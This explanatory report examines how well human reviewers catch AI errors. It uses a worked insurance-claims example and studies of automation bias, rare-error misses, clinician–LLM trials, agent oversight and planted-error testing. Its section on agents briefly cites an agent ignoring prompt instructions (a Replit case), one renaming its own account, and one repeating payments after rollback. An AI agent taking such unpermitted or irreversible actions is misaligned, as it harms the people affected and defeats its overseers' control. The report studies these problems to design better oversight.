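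### Routing by consequence

The insurer could send every recommended denial to a person, whatever the model's confidence. If the model recommends denying 10,000 claims a year, staff would review those 10,000 instead of the 20,000 on which the model is least confident. They would see all 500 wrongful denials, compared with 350 if the confidence threshold caught 70% of them. The insurer would pay the other 90,000 claims automatically, including 1,500 wrongful payments that cost it $600,000.

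A more flexible rule is to send a claim to a person whenever the expected harm from an error exceeds the cost of review. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches any error. A wrongful denial does $10,000 of harm, so a denial should go to a person if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. A wrongful payment costs $400, so the threshold for a payment is 5%. On average, 5% of the model's denials and 1.7% of its payments are wrong, so most denials would go to staff and most payments wouldn't. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, both thresholds would double.

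Calibration matters here because the rule compares a probability with a sum of money. The insurer would need to know that the chance of error on a denial was below 0.2%, which is hard to establish, especially if the model makes confident errors. A fixed rule that sends every denial to a person doesn't require this estimate.

For agents, the review has to come before the action. In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues could decide which cases needed review after the system had finished, because its only output was a verdict. An agent that issues payments may do damage before such a review. Wang and colleagues note that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse a payment, and that the restored agent may pay again. An organisation also can't rely on the system to flag problems. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool did so only 31% of the time.

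Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that use a web browser, requires a person's approval before the agent takes an irreversible action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs explicit approval before it pays for museum tickets.

The insurer should build such a rule into the software that carries out the agent's instructions, so that the agent cannot send a denial letter without a claims handler's approval. An instruction in the prompt is weaker protection, as the Replit case showed. A list of dangerous actions may also be incomplete, since few people would have thought to forbid an agent from renaming its own account "Alex Turner". It is safer to list the actions that the agent may take alone and require approval for everything else.

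## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Passing a claim to a claims handler prevents a wrong decision only if the handler notices the error and corrects it. In most of the experiments where this rate can be calculated, reviewers caught about 20% to 65% of the system's errors. They also made false overrides, replacing correct outputs with wrong ones. An organisation needs to know both rates, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also overrule every correct output.

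### Accepting wrong suggestions

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

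| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, in the last column, was more than twice as high for the most experienced radiologists as for the least experienced, but even the most experienced corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

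People may defer to wrong advice whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice lowered readers' accuracy regardless of its label.

A low catch rate also doesn't prove that reviewers deferred to the model. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%, close to the invented insurer's error rate. The pathologists agreed with the wrong diagnosis in 93 of the 120, so they caught at most 23% of the errors. But in 81 of those 93 readings, they had also been wrong without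 the model. They were right without it and wrong with it in only 12.

The pathologists missed most of these errors because the same cases were hard for both them and the model. Warning reviewers not to trust the model would do little to help them catch such errors.

### When errors become rare

People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

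Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

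Haste seems to be one reason people miss rare targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and many of the misses disappeared when they could correct their previous answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed the misses to lapses of attention. Letting reviewers undo an answer might reduce errors caused by haste, but probably not those caused by inattention.

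Adding reviewers usually reduces errors, but it can also increase them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more people's judgements reduced both misses and false alarms in most conditions, but increased misses in one experiment where only 10% of cases were targets. A majority vote among people, like one among AI models, fails on any case that most of the voters get wrong.

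The rarity effect implies that reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking a more accurate system can therefore cost more. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In Wolfe's experiment, participants would have missed about 35 tools per 1,000 displays when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. If a better model halves the number of errors, more will get through only if the reviewers' miss rate more than doubles, which is impossible if they already miss at least half.

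Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that involve searching images, so it may not apply to reading insurance claims. If the effect does apply, choosing which cases to review should help, because errors will be more common among the cases reviewers see. Errors make up 2% of all the insurer's recommendations, but 5% of its recommended denials and 7% of the 20,000 claims with the lowest confidence.

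Researchers have had limited success in reducing the effect directly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Detection of rare targets improved only when people were given bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases known to contain a target did no better than having two people read every case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports more success with motivation and with misleading feedback, but an employer could hardly keep misleading staff about their performance.

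### Whether the pair beats the model alone

If the insurer's model could decide claims alone, reviewers are worth having only if they improve on its decisions. The best-known general study of this question, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and is summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. They did worse on decisions but better on creating content.

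When people were better than the AI, a person and an AI working together usually beat either one alone, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, there was no overall effect. Few of the experiments could have tested language models like those in use today.

Later medical trials fit this pattern fairly well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with access to GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without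 it, yet the doctors who had access to it gained little.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials with more positive results. In a 2025 trial of decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also cites newer reviews that found clinicians performed better on average at several kinds of diagnosis when they used language models, although publication bias may inflate the results.

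A hospital and an insurer could therefore draw different conclusions from the same trial. A hospital that wants its doctors to make fewer mistakes should compare how they do with and without AI, and they often do better with it. The insurer should compare its model's results with and without a human reviewer, and in these trials adding a reviewer brought no clear improvement.

Tests that use written cases may underestimate what people can add, because the cases supply most of the relevant facts in a form the model can read. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient and a claims handler can phone the clinic to learn more.

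### Doctors given wrong advice

In some trials, researchers plant errors in a language model's advice to see whether doctors notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

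Doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given advice without them. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the three cases with planted errors account for the whole difference in first-choice diagnoses, the doctors got about 62% of those cases right. This figure probably overstates how often they caught the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

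KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) appears to describe the same trial and presents it as a comparison with unassisted doctors. But the comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely.

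Reviewers may catch even fewer errors when checking a draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the harm of advice from a model whose errors occurred naturally. The researchers built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

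Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and only one got worse. The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

When CORA was wrong, the doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of 92 decisions, a catch rate of 34%. They had already known the right answer in all 31. In another 17, they had known it but abandoned it. In the remaining 44, both they and CORA had been wrong, and the doctors never reached the right answer.

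CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the dermatologists were with its help. They corrected 31 of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. CORA helped the dermatologists in the study, but as its reviewers they would have made its answers less accurate overall.

### Checking a model on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can check a model on subjects they know little about. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each person answered four two-choice questions and could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer, recorded beforehand, was right on three of the four.

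Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers. On the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, participants gave the right final answer 72 times, or 38%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even the 38% overstates how well people checked the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 included accidental answers and conversations that produced no useful information. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. They therefore caught only about one in five of the model's errors through skilful questioning.

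More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, generated by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without scored 74%.

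Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer and also scored 73% overall. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw it. The group was too small to show that people do better without AI, but seeing the model's answer brought no clear benefit.

Online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An insurer's reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming the patient's name, the date and the invoice total, then accepting a misreading of the policy clause.

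### Finding errors in an agent's work

An agent's work can be harder to check than a single answer because one bad assumption may lie among dozens of reasonable steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this problem in three studies of 12 technology workers each, using Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for browser agents.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the correct saving.

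The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants only had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct, so recognising an error counted as catching it.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short account with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

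Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by drawing attention to the agent's plan rather than its execution. The ranking is tentative, because each summary covered different tasks and each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements.

In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants checked some tasks with this display and others with the original one. The published scores imply that they caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. When they found an error, the new display reduced the average time from 271 seconds to 230. But when they missed one, their confidence in the wrong verdict averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original, so their own doubts were a weaker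 sign that they had missed an error.

When an agent asks for permission before each important action, people who repeatedly approve its requests can stop paying close attention to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also cite evidence that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because it is a position paper, their work is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

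A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If 98% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of them, and so will a reviewer who approves nearly everything without reading. To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to measure how often reviewers approve requests they should refuse.

### Where the pairing worked

Many people do better with AI than alone. The dermatologists gained 12 percentage points, and the lung pathologists' diagnoses improved more often than they got worse. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a similar gain among 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, and those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher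 than those without AI.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 points for what seems to be this trial and credits the training. But if every participant had the training, the trial can only measure the effect of access to the model. Training may partly explain why the gain was much larger than in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the trials also involved different doctors in different countries.

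In the clearest successes, the model was more accurate than the unaided person. The dermatologists were right on 71% of questions and CORA on 87.5%, so most changes of mind were improvements. 110 answers went from wrong to right, and 23 went from right to wrong. The participants were also trained in the subject and could inspect some of the evidence themselves, such as a scan or a cited guideline.

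A person and a model together can outperform either alone if each knows things the other doesn't. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people using a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did worse on factual questions when they had longer conversations with the model. This suggests that some of the success came from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. That advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

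*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the reviewer can do something effective about them. If a referral letter is missing from the insurer's file, a reviewer who sees only that file may not be able to tell that the model's denial is wrong, but one who can request the letter from the clinic can get information the model lacked.

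### Explanations and citations

Organisations often ask AI systems to explain their recommendations so that people can spot mistakes. In the radiology experiment, the format of the explanation affected how often people followed a wrong diagnosis:

| What GPT-4 provided | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
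| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the ranked list, the figures show how often radiologists followed a wrong first choice. They did so more than twice as often as they followed a single wrong diagnosis, although listing alternatives might seem a good way to encourage doubt.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. The table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Some of the improvement may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, but that analysis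 left out some of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

Citations helped the dermatologists overall but made some of CORA's errors more persuasive. When CORA was right and a doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if at least one citation seemed to support CORA, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

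The doctors judged whether a citation supported the answer, so those who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more favourably. But they had some reason to trust citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Using citations as a cue will therefore usually help reviewers, but they are most likely to be misled when a wrong answer comes with a plausible source.

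### Warnings and second opinions

Warnings that flag doubtful cases seem more promising than general reminders to be careful, which weren't enough even after the 20-hour course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models.

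Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real, but it could be quite small. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the ratings for each case made the difference.

The planted errors may have made the warning look more useful than it would be in practice. If the three models shared one of ChatGPT's own mistakes, their green light could make the reviewer more likely to accept the mistake.

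Another approach is to show people the case against the model's answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning GPT-3.5. They were right more often than the others on questions the model had initially got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. Telling participants about a possible bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy.

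### Forming a judgement first

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer should make them less likely to adopt it automatically, but they can still abandon a correct decision afterward. The dermatologists recorded their own answers first, yet gave up the correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA's answer differed from theirs and was wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The paper reports the 38 new mistakes as an automation bias rate of 7%, but that understates how often the experts followed wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or agreed with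 them. Time pressure didn't change the rate, but when the experts followed wrong advice, their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so judging first may still have reduced the harm. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, and *AI Consilium* reports that doctors improved with both. The benefit of AI advice therefore doesn't depend on judging first, but this finding doesn't show which order helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors.

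For the insurer, the main advantage of having handlers judge a claim before they see the model's recommendation may be the record it creates. If a handler would have paid a claim but switches to the model's denial, the insurer can ask another person to review it. But handlers must then work through each claim in full instead of checking a finished recommendation, so the model saves much less time than it was supposed to.

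## Designing a review and deciding whether it is enough

Human review can increase an organisation's errors if reviewers add more mistakes than they correct. The organisation can estimate the net effect from the system's error rate, the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override.

### The error rate after review

Call the system's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c*, and the share of correct outputs that reviewers change into wrong ones *f*. After review, the errors that reviewers missed make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The errors they introduced, in cases where the system was right, make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding the two gives:

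error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the insurer's staff review all 100,000 recommendations, correct 60% of the model's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct recommendations. They fix 1,200 of the 2,000 errors but introduce 980 new ones by changing some of the 98,000 correct recommendations. That leaves 1,780 errors, so the 100,000 reviews remove only 220 errors and lower the error rate from 2% to 1.78%.

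Suppose a better model has an error rate of 0.2% and the reviewers perform as before. They miss 80 errors and introduce 998 new ones, so the error rate after review is 1.08%, more than five times the model's own.

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more than they introduce, which means that *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

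If reviewers catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct recommendations, review helps only when the system's error rate is above 1.64%. If the error rate is 0.2%, reviewers with the same catch rate would have to wrongly override fewer than one in about 830 correct recommendations for review to help.

The dermatologists who used CORA did not meet this condition. Given the share of its errors they caught, they would have improved on its answers only if they had changed fewer than 4.8% of the correct ones to wrong ones, but they did so for 10.4%.

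The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but both may change with the model. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors become rare, and they may overrule a better model less often. The insurer therefore needs to measure both again when it changes models.

### Reviewing every claim or only the denials

Review can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the most harmful kind, wrongful denials. The model correctly recommends paying 88,500 claims. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of these, they create 885 wrongful denials, while catching 60% of the model's own wrongful denials prevents only 300. The table compares reviewing every claim with reviewing only the 10,000 that the model recommends denying, using the earlier costs of $400 for a wrongful payment and $10,000 for a wrongful denial.

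| | Wrongful payments | Wrongful denials | All errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 | $5.6m |
| Review of every claim | 695 | 1,085 | 1,780 | $11.1m |
| Review of denials only | 1,595 | 200 | 1,795 | $2.6m |

Reviewing every decision gives the fewest errors but does the most harm. Reviewing only the denials leaves almost as many errors but cuts the harm by more than half, because reviewers who see only denials can prevent wrongful ones but cannot create them.

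Real reviewers may be more reluctant to deny a claim than to pay one, so the false-override rate could be lower for payments than for denials. But even if they wrongly overrode only 0.34% of correct payments, they would create as many wrongful denials as they prevent. An insurer that wants people to check payments could let a reviewer question a payment but require a second person to agree before changing it to a denial.

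### How many reviewers it takes

Reviewing 100,000 claims a year for ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff. An insurer with only one reviewer would have to choose between spending one minute on every claim and spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 recommended denials.

These are averages, and claims don't arrive evenly. Forty denials at ten minutes each take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which fits into a working day, but sixty take ten hours. On such busy days, the insurer can send some decisions late, bring in more staff, or let the reviewer speed up. Speeding up is the easiest choice because nobody outside the department will notice it. To prevent it, the insurer can program its software to hold every denial until a person has reviewed it, so that a shortage of reviewers appears as a backlog.

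### What happened when output doubled

One software company's experience shows what can happen when AI gives people more to review. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes go into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

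The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

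Part of this change was deliberate, because the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review. Reviewers may also read code carefully and approve it without commenting. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Nobody knows how many errors there were, so the records cannot show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of them.

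AI reviewers may not reduce the workload of human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only weak evidence that the tools don't help, because the developers under the most pressure may have been the most likely to adopt them.

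The developers rated two other measures as most helpful: giving review more support and resources, and moving some of the work to the code's author. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors run an AI review and fix what it finds before they submit their code. The insurer could similarly run its checks of totals, dates and session counts before a claim reaches a handler, so that the handler's ten minutes go to questions software can't settle.

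Organisations have also adopted opposite rules about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, which produces a free operating system, and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request. An organisation could follow either rule without knowing how many errors its reviewers would catch.

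### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The insurer can estimate the catch rate by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. It cannot calculate the rate from their ordinary corrections alone, because it doesn't know how many errors they missed.

The insurer should first work out what catch rate it needs. The model wrongly denies 500 claims a year and the limit is 300, so reviewers have to catch at least 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the wrongful denials. If they catch 60 of 100 planted wrongful denials, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%, all of it above 40%. If the insurer had planted only 25 and the reviewers had caught 15, the estimate would also be 60%, but the interval would run from 41% to 77%, with its lower end barely above 40%.

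The interval accounts only for chance, not for planted errors being easier to catch than real ones. Suppose 60 of the planted errors are wrong totals and 40 are misread policy clauses, and reviewers catch 54 of the totals and 6 of the clauses. The overall catch rate is 60%. But if misread clauses make up 80% of the model's real errors, reviewers will catch only 30% in practice, and 350 wrongful denials will get through. The planted errors should therefore have the same mix of types as the real ones, or the insurer should reweight the results to match that mix.

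The best errors to plant are ones the model has already made. The insurer has some from its tests before release, when experts established the right answers. It can change names and dates so that an old claim looks current. An engineer who makes up an error will probably choose one that comes easily to mind and leave the evidence against it in plain view.

The number of planted errors also matters. About 42 (5%) of the 833 denials the model recommends in an average month are wrong. If the insurer added 100 planted errors in one month, about 15% of the denials in the queue would be wrong, and reviewers might catch a larger share of them because errors had become more common. Spread over a year, the same 100 would raise the share of wrong denials only to about 6%. An insurer that needs an answer before launch can't wait a year, so it may have to accept a result that somewhat overstates how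 well reviewers catch errors, and repeat the test later at a slower pace.

The software must intercept planted cases after the reviewer has decided, so that no patient receives a letter about one. The insurer should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. It should avoid using the results to rank individuals. If five reviewers split 100 planted errors evenly and one catches 12 of 20, the interval for that reviewer's catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one.

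### Measuring false overrides

A reviewer who knows about the planted errors can catch more of them by rejecting more recommendations of every kind. The insurer therefore has to measure the false-override rate over the same period. This is the share of correct recommendations shown to reviewers that they changed. An expert panel can re-examine each claim where the reviewer changed the recommendation, without knowing which answer came from the model.

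If reviewers change 10 of 1,000 correct recommendations, the rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Whether that is precise enough depends on what they review. If they review every claim, the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, and they catch 60% of its errors, they add as many errors as they remove when they change about 1.2% of correct recommendations. The interval includes 1.2%, so this sample couldn't show whether the review reduces errors or adds to them.

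A review limited to denials can tolerate far more false overrides. Each one turns a correct denial into a wrongful payment, and the insurer's limit for wrongful payments is 2,700 a year. The model already makes 1,500, so reviewers could wrongly overturn another 1,200, or about 12% of the 9,500 correct denials. The insurer can encourage reviewers to give patients the benefit of the doubt, since the insurer itself bears the cost of the extra wrongful payments.

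### What reviewers need

A low catch rate shows that a review is failing, but it doesn't explain why. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for noticing and correcting errors. For someone reviewing individual decisions, these amount to six requirements: the reviewer must have enough time, independent evidence, competence, and the authority to refuse, must face no penalty for refusing, and must be reviewing a decision that somebody can still stop.

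A shortage of time is the easiest to detect, because the software can record how long each case is open. If a claim file takes eight minutes to read and the typical approval takes 40 seconds, reviewers are not reading the files. The insurer can also compare catch rates on quiet and busy days. But time alone may not be enough. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes checking each of GPT-4's answers online did no better than if they had copied the answers.

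Independent evidence is information other than the model's own account of the case that reviewers can use to check the recommendation. Reviewers who lack it will catch planted errors that are visible on the screen but miss those that require the original documents or a call to the clinic. Records of which documents reviewers open will often also show that they lack independent evidence.

Reviewers who lack competence will miss errors even with the whole file and plenty of time. The insurer can test for this by having reviewers decide a sample of claims without any recommendation and comparing their answers with an expert panel's. Competence can also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea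 to AI agents and recommend that organisations rotate reviewers and preserve the skills of the underlying job. The insurer could reserve some claims for handlers to decide from scratch, which would keep them in practice and also provide test results.

Reviewers have authority to refuse only if their refusal determines what happens next. A handler who can only attach a note to a denial lacks that authority, because someone else makes the decision. A record of overrides that supervisors reversed without new evidence is a warning sign. Authority can also go unused when people share it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them, since each could assume the other was checking.

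Formal authority to override an AI does little if reviewers are penalized for using it. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The penalty may be as small as having to fill out a form to refuse a recommendation when approving it takes one click. To detect this, the insurer can check whether overrides drop near the end of the month, when staff are trying to meet a target, or after a manager questions someone's refusals. It can also ask reviewers to reconsider some approved cases on paid time without a target. If they then find many errors they had let through, they probably had the skill to catch them but not the incentive.

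Lastly, the reviewer must be able to override a decision before it takes effect. An organisation can check this by comparing the time of each override with the time the decision took effect. If a decision letter goes out on Monday night and the override comes on Tuesday, the reviewer can only start a correction. For an agent that deletes files or sends money, even a minute's delay in review may be too long.

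A review may fail for several reasons at once, such as too little time, poor evidence or inadequate training, so fixing one may change little. An organisation can test their effects by changing one at a time, planting errors again after each change, and measuring the share that reviewers catch. If an insurer doubles the time per claim and its reviewers still catch only 30% of the planted errors, it should look at the evidence they are given and their training before it hires more people.

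### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers some of these conditions for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

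| Condition | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Not mentioned, though "necessary support" might include it |
| Independent evidence | Not mentioned; two people must separately verify a match in remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Competence | Required |
| Authority to refuse | Required |
| No penalty for refusing | Not mentioned |
| A decision that can still be stopped | Partly covered by the power to override, reverse or halt |

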